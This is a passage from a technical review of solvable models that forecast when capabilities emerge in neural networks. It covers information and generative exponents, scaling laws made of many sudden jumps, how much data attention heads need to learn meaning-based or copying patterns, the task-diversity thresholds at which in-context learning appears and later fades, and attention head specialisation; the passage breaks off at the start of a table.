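All these exponents assume that training uses each example once. Abbe and colleagues guessed that repeated passes over the same data would reduce the number of examples to about d^(L/2), which is d^(3/2) for a leap of 3. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). They showed that two gradient steps on the same batch are enough to give a clear overlap with x³ − 3x when the number of examples is proportional to d. In their simulations with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples, training that took a fresh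 batch at every step learned nothing about this target.

With squared error, the first gradient is linear in each label y, so the first step can find a direction only if y itself correlates with something the network computes. After that step, the weights depend on each example's label. When the same example is used again, the gradient multiplies its label by terms that already depend on that label, so the network in effect trains on transformed labels such as y² or y³.

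To see why this helps, let z be the input along the teacher's direction and y = z³ − 3z. The average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, so there is no linear signal, but cubing the labels creates one, since the average of y³·z is 324. For an even function such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, no transformation of the labels can produce a linear signal, because z and −z always have the same label. Dandi and colleagues prove that, with a batch of this size, no fixed number of steps finds such a direction. They say symmetry causes the same difficulty in the specialisation of committee machines.

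| Target | Information exponent | Examples needed, each used once | One batch of order d, reused for a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 1 | d | finds the direction |
| x² | 2 | d ln d | does not |
| x³ − 3x | 3 | d² | finds the direction |
| x⁴ − 6x² + 3 | 4 | d³ | does not |

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) studied which targets remain hard to learn when an algorithm can transform the labels in any way. Their generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation can achieve. If it is g, a fast algorithm can learn the target from about d^(g/2) examples, or about d if g is 1 or 2. They prove that no algorithm in one broad class can succeed with fewer, and they derive the same limit for others from a standard conjecture. All four targets in the table have a generative exponent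 of 1 or 2, so a fast algorithm can learn each from about d examples. The d³ in the last row comes from single-pass training on squared error. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents, so some targets are hard for every known fast method.

Noise can make even apparently easy targets take a lot of computation to learn. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that, under heavy noise, a large statistical-to-computational gap can open even where the generative exponent suggests none. It attributes the gap in the specialisation of committee machines to the same cause.

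The predicted emergence time therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. When the same network learns x³ − 3x with 1,000 inputs, one of the two training schemes needs roughly a thousand times as many examples as the other. A forecast needs to specify the loss function, the step size and the number of passes over the data.

### Many jumps and a smooth loss curve

The loss of large neural networks usually falls smoothly, as a power of training time, data or model size. These scaling laws seem hard to reconcile with features that appear suddenly, unless the total loss is a sum over many features that appear at different times.

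In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a problem with five tasks. Part of each input specifies the task, and the rest is a string of 32 bits. For each task, the network has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and it has to discover which three. The kth most common task occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.6.

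The solvable model has the correct function for each task built in and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is a product of two weights, so it follows the linear network's equation, with the speed multiplied by the task's frequency. The time a task takes to emerge is therefore inversely proportional to its frequency. The second task should take 3 times as long to emerge as the first, and the fifth 13 times as long.

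A real network learns more slowly than the model because it must also find the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues measured this delay by training a two-layer network on a single task, and the model matched the network's training when they slowed the model down by a factor of 22. With that one number fixed, the model predicted when each of the five tasks would emerge in a network trained on all of them. They repeated the procedure for the other two control parameters, the number of training examples and the number of hidden units. A single task needed about 800 examples of its own, which implies about 1,350 training examples in total for the most common of the five tasks and 17,700 for the rarest. A single task also needed about four hidden units, or 20 for all five tasks.

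The model predicted well when real networks would start learning each task, but they took longer to finish learning it. They also improved more abruptly than the model as data grew. The results for width varied a lot between runs, because a small network sometimes used its units for a rare task instead of a common one. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five tasks and found that the times at which it learned them scaled with the predicted power of k.

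This is a strong result for forecasting because a measurement on one task predicted when others would emerge. The prediction worked because the tasks were equally difficult, did not depend on each other and had known frequencies. The model cannot represent non-linear interactions between skills, so it cannot capture the staircase, where learning one feature makes the next easier to find.

With a very large number of tasks, the same model produces a scaling law. By time T, the network has learned the tasks up to a rank proportional to T^(1/1.6), and the tasks beyond that rank make up the remaining loss. Adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to T^(−0.375), so ten times the training cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4. Each task still appears in its own sudden rise, but learning the hundredth task removes only about 0.6% of the loss remaining at that point. One could therefore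 extrapolate the total loss accurately without being able to predict when that task will emerge.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result without building in any features. Their teacher has many hidden units with perpendicular directions, and the pth unit's contribution is proportional to p^(−β). The activation is even, with information exponent k above 2. Under online training with small steps and very small starting weights, the student finds the pth direction after a number of steps proportional to p^β d^(k/2−1), divided by the learning rate. Once the student has found a direction, that part of the error disappears and the remaining hidden units move towards other directions.

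For the activation x⁴ − 6x² + 3, suitably scaled, the squared overlap with a direction of strength a starts at some small q₀ and grows as

q(t) = 1/(1/q₀ − 8at)

This formula holds while q is small, and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(8aq₀). With 2,048 inputs, a typical q₀ is 1/2,048. After 90% of that time, q is still only 0.005, and after 99% it is 0.05. The rise is much more sudden than in the linear network, and it takes up a smaller fraction of the training time as the number of inputs grows.

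Ren and colleagues simulated a teacher with 1,024 hidden units and β = 0.8. The separate jumps added up to a smooth power law, and the best loss for a given amount of computation fell slightly faster than the predicted power of −1/3. They trained on the exact expected loss rather than sampled examples, so the simulation did not test the effect of noise.

The formula for q also shows that the waiting time depends on the product of a and q₀. Because q₀ varies with the random starting weights, strength alone does not determine the order in which features are learned. A hidden unit that starts with twice the squared overlap finds its direction in half the time, so two features of similar strength can appear in either order. Predicting the order for a particular run would require measuring the starting overlaps, which is possible only if the features are already known.

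## How much data does one attention head need to learn the right pattern?

An attention head can set its weights according to the tokens' meaning or their position in the sequence. Cui and colleagues built a task in which these two mechanisms compete, and calculated how much data is needed for the meaning-based one to become the better solution. The copy head that Lavie and colleagues study uses only position, and the alternative to it is a plain average over the whole sequence. The data requirement grows with the number of inputs per token in the first theory and with the length of the sequence in the second.

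### Position against meaning

In Cui and colleagues' model, each token is a list of d Gaussian random numbers and the head has a single trainable weight vector, Q. Multiplying a token by Q gives one number, h, and the score between two tokens is the product of their h values. The teacher works the same way with a hidden vector Q*, but mixes the result with a fixed pattern that ignores the tokens:

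teacher's attention = (1 − ω) × weights based on meaning + ω × fixed weights

The main test uses sequences of two tokens. In the fixed pattern, each token puts a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. If both tokens have h = 1 under the teacher's vector, the first token's two scores are equal, so its meaning-based weights are both 0.5. If the second token has h = −1 instead, the scores are 1 and −1, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. With ω = 0.3, the first token's final weight on itself is 0.53 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

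The student can reproduce either part of this mixture. It adds a position code to the first token and the negative of that code to the second, which shifts their h values by m and −m. The order parameter m is the overlap between Q and the position code, and θ is the overlap between Q and the teacher's vector Q*. If the tokens contributed nothing, m = 0.45 would give scores of 0.2 and −0.2 and match the fixed weights exactly. But Q multiplies the tokens as well as their position codes, so the tokens' random content adds noise to the scores.

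The equations have a positional solution, with m > 0 and θ = 0, and a semantic solution, with m = 0 and θ > 0. Cui and colleagues found no other solution with a lower training loss. The positional solution has the lower loss below a critical sample complexity, α_c, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. The two solutions are separate minima, so both overlaps jump at α_c, as in a first-order transition. The threshold generally rises with ω, because when the teacher relies more on the fixed pattern, each example carries less information about meaning.

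To test this, the researchers set ω = 0.3 and d = 1,000 and averaged over 24 random instances at each value of α. They ran gradient descent twice, starting once from the position code and once from the teacher's vector, and compared the final losses. The losses, overlaps and test error agreed well with the theory.

They also compared the head with a 2 × 2 table of trainable weights that can only represent positional patterns. With four numbers to fit and at least hundreds of examples, the table quickly learns the teacher's average attention and then stops improving. In the main test, it beats the attention head as long as the head uses the positional solution. The head overtakes it only at a second threshold, α_l, which was never below α_c in any setting they tried. Between the two thresholds, a head can have the right mechanism and still predict worse than the table, so dating the mechanism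 by when the head overtakes the table could place it too late.

### What training finds without help

The main weakness of these experiments is that they start training at the teacher's vector, which requires already knowing the answer. The results therefore confirm the theory's description of the loss landscape but provide little evidence about the path training takes through it.

Cui and colleagues also ran Adam 140 times from random starts at α = 2. At d = 100, some runs reached the semantic minimum and others reached the positional one. At larger d, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither. This complicates forecasting because the equations describe the minima more accurately as d grows, but training from a random start becomes less likely to find the semantic one.

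The threshold α_c is also weaker than the committee machine's data threshold, below which no method could specialise. The semantic minimum can exist below α_c as a local minimum, so a lucky training run could still settle in it. Above α_c, the semantic minimum is the best solution, but training may not find it.

A test score may not show which mechanism a network has learned. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small transformer to count how often each token occurs in a sequence of 15. They held either the positional or the semantic weights at zero while training the rest, then trained all the weights together. Both versions stayed close to the solutions they had already reached. In one, attention hardly depended on the tokens and later layers did the counting, while in the other, tokens attended to identical tokens. Both reached almost 100% accuracy.

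Some of the solvable model's simplifications affect its predictions more than others. The model uses the same weights for both sides of the score, whereas a standard transformer has separate query weights (for the token being updated) and key weights (for the token it attends to). When Cui and colleagues trained heads with separate weights, it took somewhat more data for the semantic solution to prevail. Correlated tokens had a similar effect. Adding a trainable value matrix, which transforms the tokens before the head averages them, barely changed the amount of data at which the transition occurred. The kind of transition stayed the same in all three cases, but a numerical forecast from the simple model would have been inaccurate in the first two.

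### Reducing the copy head to two numbers

In Lavie and colleagues' main example, the network must copy the last token of a 25-token sequence to the first position, with tokens drawn from a vocabulary of five. Unlike Cui and colleagues' head, this network learns all its parameters, including its token codes, position codes and output weights.

The theory is Bayesian. Its prior gives each weight a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, which has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Bayes' rule turns this prior into a posterior over all the weights by making settings more probable if their outputs fit the labels. The researchers then add up the probabilities of all the weight settings that produce the same attention pattern G, so a pattern that many settings can produce has an advantage over one that requires a rare combination. The resulting posterior over attention patterns is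 proportional to e^(−S(G)), where S is an effective loss with one part from the prior and one from the data.

With 25 tokens, G still has 625 entries. The copy task treats all positions alike, apart from the link between each token and its predecessor, and this symmetry suggests looking only at patterns of the form

G = a × U + c × C/√L

L is the sequence length, U has every entry equal to 1/L, and C has a 1 for the previous token and 0 everywhere else. The order parameter a measures uniform averaging, and c measures copying. A plain average has a = 1 and c = 0, while perfect copying has a = 0 and c = √L, which is 5 in this example. Substituting this form into S gives an effective loss in a and c. The minimum of this loss gives the predicted attention pattern for a given number of training sequences.

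### Why softmax jumps and linear attention does not

For linear attention, reversing the signs of a and c doesn't change what the network can compute, because the output weights can reverse sign too. The effective loss therefore has the same symmetry as the quadratic-plus-quartic example, which allows a second-order transition. The prior determines which component appears first. In the main example, its penalty is about 0.7a² for averaging and 24c² for copying, in the same units.

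Averaging takes less data to learn than copying, and it helps on its own because it shows which tokens are common in the sequence. In the theory, a starts to grow continuously from zero at about 23 sequences. Copying becomes favourable at around 322, where the landscape near the origin also begins to slope down in the direction of c. By then a has already broken the symmetry, and it affects c much as the slight tilt did in the earlier crossover example, so copying grows smoothly. In the experiments, copying replaced averaging beyond about 400 sequences.

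Softmax weights sum to one, so a = 1 − c/√L and only c can vary. The head cannot ignore the context and by default averages it uniformly. To give the previous token more weight, the head must score it higher than the others. The gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the ratio between their weights, and the prior penalizes the square of this gap.

At c = 1, for instance, the previous token gets 23% of the attention and each of the other 24 gets 3.2%. The ratio is 7.25, its logarithm is about 2, and the penalty is about 4. Linear attention has a penalty of 24 at the same c, but the two penalties are nearly equal when c is close to zero. In long sequences, softmax's penalty for a little copying outweighs the benefit, but its penalty for a lot of copying is far smaller than the initial rise would suggest. A second valley can therefore form, separated from the uniform average by a barrier.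 At about 300 sequences, the new valley becomes the deeper one and the best solution jumps to it.

The two designs thus start copying at similar amounts of data in this example, but only linear attention has an averaging stage first, and the length of that stage depends on the task. In the formulas for linear attention, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 14 with a vocabulary of five, but by a factor of only 1.8 with a vocabulary of 50 and the same sequence length. A forecast that copying would follow a long averaging plateau could therefore fail with a larger vocabulary.

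### Tests of the copy-head theory

The theory describes a probability distribution over networks, so the most direct test is to sample from it. Lavie and colleagues did this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. They also trained networks with Adam, which is closer to normal practice. Both methods reproduced the softmax jump, and their results agreed closely. The predicted boundary also followed the measured drop in loss as the researchers varied the sequence length and vocabulary size.

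For softmax, every Adam run escaped the old valley and reached the best solution. This suggests that the barrier was too low to matter at these sizes, though it could still matter in a much larger system.

The evidence for linear attention is weaker. Some Adam runs ended in worse minima, and the researchers reported only the runs that reached the best one. Near the crossover, the sampled networks also deviated from the theory's predictions for a while. The valley for averaging was becoming unstable, fluctuations were large, and the networks had attention patterns that no combination of a and c can describe.

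The calculation rests on several further assumptions:

- The size of the token codes goes to infinity first, and the sequence length afterwards.
- The noise on the labels is large compared with the network's errors.
- Tokens are independent and equally likely, whereas in text some words are far more common than others and neighbouring words are related.
- Each position can attend to the whole sequence, including later tokens, and the network receives the correct answer at every position. A language model sees only earlier tokens and learns by predicting the next one.
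- A single matrix replaces the separate query and key weights. Lavie and colleagues show that this leaves the prior over attention patterns unchanged when the token codes are much larger than the sequence is long.

They think the natural next step is to study a two-layer transformer that sees only earlier tokens, partly because the second layer of the induction head might change the kind of transition.

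### What the two theories take as given

| | Cui and colleagues | Lavie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern to learn | match tokens by meaning | attend to the previous token |
| Competing pattern | attend by position | average the whole sequence |
| Learned weights | one vector | token codes, position codes, attention and output weights |
| Quantities taken to infinity | inputs per token and number of examples, in a fixed ratio | size of token codes, then sequence length |
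| Data needed (softmax) | proportional to d | roughly L ln²L |
| Adam without a head start | either minimum, or neither | best solution in every softmax run |

Position is the easy fallback for Cui and colleagues' head, which needs more data to do better, but the copy head has to learn to use position. Positional patterns therefore can't be assumed to come first. The order depends on what the alternative is and how much data it takes to learn.

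The two data requirements also depend on different properties of the network. Doubling d doubles the number of examples at Cui and colleagues' threshold, because the head has to find one unknown direction in d dimensions. The copy-head theory assumes infinitely large token codes, so its data requirement depends on the number of positions rather than the size of the codes. Applying either theory to a real attention head would first require knowing whether the head's mechanism depends on content or on position.

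Both calculations also start from a known pattern, as teacher–student models do, so neither would reveal a third mechanism the researchers had not thought to include.

### Retrieving a single token

Language models often have to find one relevant item in a long context. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a solvable version of this task. Only one token in each sequence determines the output, and its position is random. A hidden direction, k*, marks the relevant token. In one version, that token is the one with the largest overlap with k*. A second hidden direction, v*, determines what to read from the token, so the head has to learn both directions.

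With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest error any method could achieve, because the probability of each token being the relevant one, given all the tokens, is itself a softmax of the overlaps with k*. A head that has learned k* and v* only has to scale its scores correctly. Linear attention can't represent these probabilities. In the version of the task where the relevant token is the one with the largest overlap, linear attention has an error of 0.66 for 10 tokens and 0.93 for 100, where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Softmax has zero error at both lengths.

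This fits a pattern in larger models. Duranthon and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and colleagues (2024), who trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Alternatives to softmax attention did about as well as softmax on general language tasks but consistently worse on retrieval.

With limited data, softmax is no longer optimal, but it still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting tested. The researchers trained heads from random starts on three-token sequences, and the results closely matched the replica prediction. These heads evidently did not get stuck in bad minima, at least with a well-chosen penalty on large weights. Softmax attention therefore does not always have the trouble with random starts that Cui and colleagues encountered.

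However, the task does have a statistical-to-computational gap. Without label noise, better solutions become possible in principle at α = 1, or one example per input dimension. But any algorithm that starts with no information about the hidden directions and improves its estimate locally stays at a worse solution until α reaches a higher threshold. The gap widens as sequences get longer and narrows as the relevant token becomes easier to recognise. A forecast based on short sequences could therefore be too early for long ones, even if better solutions became possible at the same α for both.

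### Heads that learn many directions

The attention heads studied by Cui and colleagues and by Duranthon and colleagues compute their scores from one direction in the space of token codes, but heads in real transformers can use many. The number of independent directions is the rank of the matrix that turns pairs of tokens into scores. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) extended the theory to ranks that grow in proportion to d and calculated the best performance that any method could achieve. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, then solved the more practical case of a head trained by minimising a loss with a penalty on large weights.

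Such a head has on the order of d² numbers to learn, so the number of examples it needs also grows as d². For two-token sequences without noise, and a teacher whose rank is half of d, the formula for perfect recovery gives about 0.21d² examples, or about 2,100 for d = 100 and 210,000 for d = 1,000. In Cui and colleagues' model, α = 1.5 would correspond to only 1,500 examples at d = 1,000. A forecast that assumes the wrong rank could therefore be off by a factor of a hundred or more, which is much larger than any discrepancy between theory and experiment described so far.

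The loss is again non-convex, but Adam reached the predicted training and test errors in networks with d = 100. The amount of data needed also depends on how the weights are parameterized. The usual design multiplies two smaller matrices, for queries and keys, and a penalty on their weights then favours a product of low rank. If the teacher's rank r is much smaller than d, this design needs on the order of dr examples, while training the product directly needs on the order of d². With d = 1,000 and r = 10, that means roughly ten thousand examples rather than a million. Replacing the two matrices with one, as Lavie and colleagues do, is therefore harmless for some questions about attention, but here it would greatly overestimate the data needed to learn a low-rank pattern.

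Boncoraglio and colleagues also consider teachers whose directions have decreasing strengths, with the ith proportional to i^(−γ). As the data increase, the head recovers the directions one after another, strongest first. Each recovered direction appears as an isolated large value in the spectrum of the trained weights (a list of how strongly the weight matrix acts along each of its directions), while noise produces a continuous mass of small values. The number of isolated values therefore shows how many directions the head has learned, even when the test error falls smoothly.

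When regularisation is weak and the number of examples n is between d and d², the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks roughly as (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)), until an overfitting term dominates. For γ = 0.75, ten times the data cuts this part of the error by a factor of about 2.2. This result depends on the equations holding outside the limit for which the researchers derived them. They assume this based on simulations and related results for simpler networks.

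These results concern the best solution for a given amount of data. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) instead follows heads of large rank through training, and finds that learning has a fast part and a slow part. It also finds that a finite set of order parameters still describes the loss landscape, but an exact description of the path training takes through it requires infinitely many.

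## How varied must the tasks be before a model learns from context?

The attention heads in the previous section learn one rule during training and apply it to every input. A language model can also learn a new rule from its prompt. For example, if the prompt contains a few English sentences with Italian translations, the model can translate the next sentence without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Whether it develops depends partly on how many different tasks the training data contain.

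The standard test case is linear regression. Each training sequence contains ℓ examples, each a list x of d numbers with a label y = w·x + noise, and then a new x whose label the model must predict. The vector w is the task. It stays the same within a sequence, and each sequence takes its w from a fixed pool of k random vectors. A model can make the prediction in two ways:

- **Memorising:** it stores the k vectors, weights each by how well it fits the examples, and uses the weighted average.
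- **In-context learning:** it ignores the pool and fits a vector to the examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose d = 1, the pool contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and the noise has variance 0.25. If the true task is w = 0.5 and the examples (x, y) are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), ridge regression gives 0.48, but memorising gives almost exactly 1. If the true task is w = 1 and the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), ridge regression gives 0.95 and memorising again gives almost exactly 1. Memorising is better on the training tasks, so it has the lowest possible training loss. Unless the pool is enormous, a model that handles new tasks well has not reached that minimum.

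### The experiments that posed the question

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers on this problem with d = 8 and up to 16 examples per sequence. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the networks behaved like the memorising solution and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression.

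To locate a threshold, the researchers increased the number of training sequences per task. Extra training moved the network towards memorising if the pool of tasks was small, and towards ridge regression if it was large. The threshold lay between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks, and roughly doubled each time d doubled. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it, and making a small transformer wider or deeper raised it.

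### An exact solution for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues solved the problem for a single head with linear attention in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024). They set a few weights to zero, after which the head works in two steps. It first averages the products of y and x over the examples, which gives a noisy estimate of w, up to a known factor. It then corrects this estimate with a trained matrix Γ and multiplies the result by the new x. The prediction is linear in the entries of Γ, so training is a ridge regression with an explicit solution.

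The theory takes d to infinity while three ratios stay fixed:

- c = ℓ/d, because estimating the d entries of w takes on the order of d examples.
- κ = k/d, because estimating how the tasks vary takes on the order of d tasks.
- τ = n/d², where n is the number of training sequences, because Γ has about d² entries.

Doubling d therefore doubles the context length and the number of tasks required, and quadruples the number of training sequences.

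Let ρ be the noise variance and q = (1 + ρ)/c. The pool of tasks affects the error through a single function of q:

m = 2/(b + √(b² + 4q/κ)), where b = 1 + q − 1/κ

Write m′ for its derivative with respect to q, and R for ρ + q − q²m. With no penalty on large weights and τ above 1, the errors are

error on training tasks = Rτ/(τ − 1)

error on new tasks = R − q²(m + (1 + q)m′) + (1 + q)mR/(τ − 1)

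On this scale, always answering zero gives an error of 1 + ρ. Both errors grow without bound as τ approaches 1, where the head has just enough weights to fit every training sequence exactly. With many tasks, long contexts and ρ = 0.01, the error on new tasks is 0.2 at τ = 0.9, 1.0 at τ = 0.99 and 0.02 at τ = 2. More data can therefore make the head worse before making it better, although a penalty on large weights flattens the peak.

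The gap between the two errors measures how much the head depends on having seen a task before. The table gives this gap for d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, with unlimited training sequences.

| Tasks in the pool | Gap with 1,000 examples per sequence | Gap with unlimited examples per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0 |

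In the last column, the gap equals 1 − κ until the number of tasks reaches d, and is exactly zero after that. This is a continuous phase transition. Fewer than d task vectors cannot span all d directions. The head learns to ignore the remaining directions because they contain only noise during training, but a new task has, on average, a fraction 1 − κ of its squared length in them. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to tasks that vary in only r of the d directions, and finds the transition at r tasks instead of d. With contexts of finite length, as in the middle column, the transition becomes a crossover.

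### Comparison with trained transformers

Simulations of the linear head at d = 100 matched the formulas closely. Lu and colleagues then trained ordinary softmax transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80. The error curves for different d roughly coincided when plotted against n/d². The theory predicts that the number of sequences at the error peak grows as d², and the measured exponents ranged from 1.66 to 2.13 depending on the architecture. In a transformer with two blocks, the performance gap between new and training tasks closed at somewhat fewer than d tasks.

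For d = 8, however, the theory puts the transition at 8 tasks, and Raventós and colleagues' threshold is at least 2,000 times higher. The theory's threshold marks where the gap closes in a linear head, while theirs marks where further training stops favouring memorising. A linear head cannot represent the memorising solution, whose weights depend exponentially on how well each stored task fits, so longer training cannot make it switch to memorising. A forecast based on k = d would correctly predict how the threshold grows with dimension, but could badly underestimate the number of tasks needed for in-context learning to last.

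Numerical predictions have worked where theory and experiment are more closely matched. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) uses the replica method to predict a crossover at about 40 tasks for a generalisation of the regression task with d = 24. In its experiments, the crossover falls between 24 and 48 tasks.

### In-context learning that fades

A network might learn from context first and lose the ability later, because memorising has the lower training loss. Singh, Chan and colleagues observed this in transformers trained on sequences of handwritten characters and labels (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023). The network could either copy the label of a matching character in the prompt or recall the label from its weights. The researchers distinguished the two by testing it on prompts with randomly reassigned labels.

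In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the ability to use the prompt rose, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed this because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Using more classes of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights appeared to prevent it.

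Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found the same effect with Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. A two-layer transformer could either identify which stored chain had produced a sequence or use an induction head to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself. With 128 training chains, the model began estimating probabilities from the sequence after about 600 steps. Its predictions for new chains then got worse, while those for the training chains did not. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains to learn in context, probably because it memorised faster.

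### A race with two thresholds

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) identified two thresholds in the Markov-chain task. The lower one, at about 94 chains, comes from competition between two circuits. Whichever predicts well first gains influence over the output, and the other then receives weaker training signals. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head early or never formed one.

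The researchers tested this explanation by slowing down learning in the induction head alone, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the memorising circuit the identity of each chain raised the threshold tenfold. The variety of the data was the same in both cases, so variety alone does not determine the threshold.

In-context learning appears and is later replaced by memorising when the number of chains, K, is between 94 and about 7,000. The time it lasts grows as 1/(7,000 − K)², so it should last about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. Above 7,000, the network apparently cannot store the chains and never memorises them. This upper threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite training run can show that the network would never memorise.

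### Predicting the start and the end

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces part of this behaviour with equations that describe how training proceeds. The loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) predict how much data it takes for in-context learning to appear and then to give way.

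In their model, each document draws its words independently from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of frequencies for the V words in the vocabulary. The in-context solution estimates these frequencies from the document so far. After t words, it assigns a probability of (j + 1)/(t + V) to a word that has occurred j times. The memorising solution stores the D topics and infers which one generated the document.

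To learn the in-context rule from data, a model must estimate about V² numbers, however many topics there are. The rule becomes worthwhile once the error in those estimates is smaller than the benefit G, the average reduction in loss compared with treating all words as equally likely. This happens after about V²/(2G) training words. To store the topics instead, the model must estimate about DV numbers, which takes about DV words.

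For V = 32, D = 512 and documents of 128 words, G is about 0.23. In-context learning should therefore appear at roughly 2,200 training words, or 17 documents, and end at around 16,400 words, or 128 documents. Doubling the number of topics delays the end but does not change when in-context learning starts. With fewer than about 70 topics, the in-context stage should not appear.

One-block transformers followed both scaling laws without fitted parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen trained separate networks on corpora of different sizes and tuned the settings for each, so the results describe the effect of the amount of data, not what happens during a single run. They conclude that in-context learning must eventually fade as the corpus grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. The upper threshold in the Markov-chain experiments may be a limit of this kind.

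### Counting tasks is not enough

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) dispute that the number of tasks is the right control parameter. They analysed kernel regression, a method with fixed features that cannot form new circuits, on the linear regression problem. As the data increase, it learns the memorising solution in stages, starting with the average training task. Once it has also learned how the tasks spread around that average, it comes close to ridge regression. It then becomes a memoriser as it learns finer details of the task pool. In-context learning is thus a partly learned version of memorising, and its fading is not in itself evidence of competing circuits. Gibson and colleagues' interventions are better evidence, because they acted on one circuit at a time.

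On this account, a pool delays memorising if it looks Gaussian, since a Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its average and spread. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers, using pools of 256 tasks with d = 8. The pools had the same average and spread but differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. Transformers trained on an ordinary random pool began to memorise first. Reducing the pool's excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual size delayed memorising, and with no excess kurtosis, the network kept generalising throughout training. Since every pool had the same number of tasks, a forecast based on that number alone would have missed these differences.

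### What a forecast has to include

The control parameter in these models is a property of the data mixture, so a developer could in principle measure it before training. For text, however, Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks or measure their variety. Turnbull and Simon's result means that even a correct count of tasks would leave out something important.

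A forecast must cover when the mechanism fades as well as when it emerges. Training loss keeps falling while the mechanism fades, so researchers have to test the model on tasks that the training data do not contain. Park and colleagues found a partial substitute for such tests. They described the network's predictions as a weighted mixture of four simple algorithms, and mixture weights fitted on the training chains alone predicted how well the network would do on new chains at the same point in training. Near the lower threshold, where the network's initial weights decide the outcome, even a perfect theory of the data could give only a probability.

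In-context learning may not have a single start and end point in language models' training either. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that it develops as several capabilities, each on its own timetable.

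## When do several attention heads take on different roles?

Each layer of a transformer runs many attention heads in parallel. The heads start from random weights with no assigned roles, yet in a trained language model one head may attend to the previous token while another links verbs to their subjects. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) calculate how much data heads need before they specialise. Their model is the attention counterpart of the committee machine, and they compare it with small BERT language models. In those models, heads that follow syntax appear only once the dataset is large enough.

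### Finding one token in a sequence

The task is a version of single-location regression, the retrieval task that Duranthon and colleagues solved for a single head. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) introduced the retrieval task in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, with an example from sentiment analysis. The network reads two sentences and has to judge whether the second is positive or negative, and changing one word reverses the correct answer. They acknowledge that the task leaves out much of real language, where sequences vary in length, tokens depend on each other and several tokens can matter at once.

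In the version with several heads, each token is a list of D numbers containing Gaussian noise. One token also contains a signal, and the network has to output that token. The signal combines a few hidden directions, or features, which are the same in every sequence, but the amount of each feature can vary. A feature's strength ν is the average square of its amount. The signal is hard to detect from a token's length alone because, with D = 2,000 and a strength of 2, it raises the expected squared length only from 2,000 to 2,002.

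Each head has one trainable vector, scores each token by its overlap with that vector, and applies softmax as usual. The layer then averages the outputs of all its heads. Two small tables of order parameters describe the result. One contains the overlap m between each head and each feature, and the other contains the overlap q between each pair of heads.

Catteau and colleagues derive equations for m and q with the replica method, assuming the simplest pattern of overlaps between replicas. Nobody has proved this assumption for their loss, which has several minima, so confidence in the theory depends on its agreement with simulations.

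### Why two heads should split up

The simplest case has two heads and two features. One feature is constant, and the other flips its sign at random from sequence to sequence. Both heads can follow the constant feature, but a head that gives high scores to the positive version of the flipping feature gives low scores to the negative version.

An idealised example with ten tokens and no noise in the scores shows why two heads do better when they take different roles. If both heads follow the positive version, they find the right token in half the sequences and miss it completely in the other half, for an average error of 0.28. If each head follows a different sign, one of them is right in every sequence, so half the attention always goes to the right token and the error is 0.14. The average is lower because the squared error penalises a complete miss four times as heavily as a half miss.

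### Different heads without a useful mechanism

Catteau and colleagues find three phases.

| Phase | Overlap with constant feature | Overlap with flipping feature | Difference between the heads |
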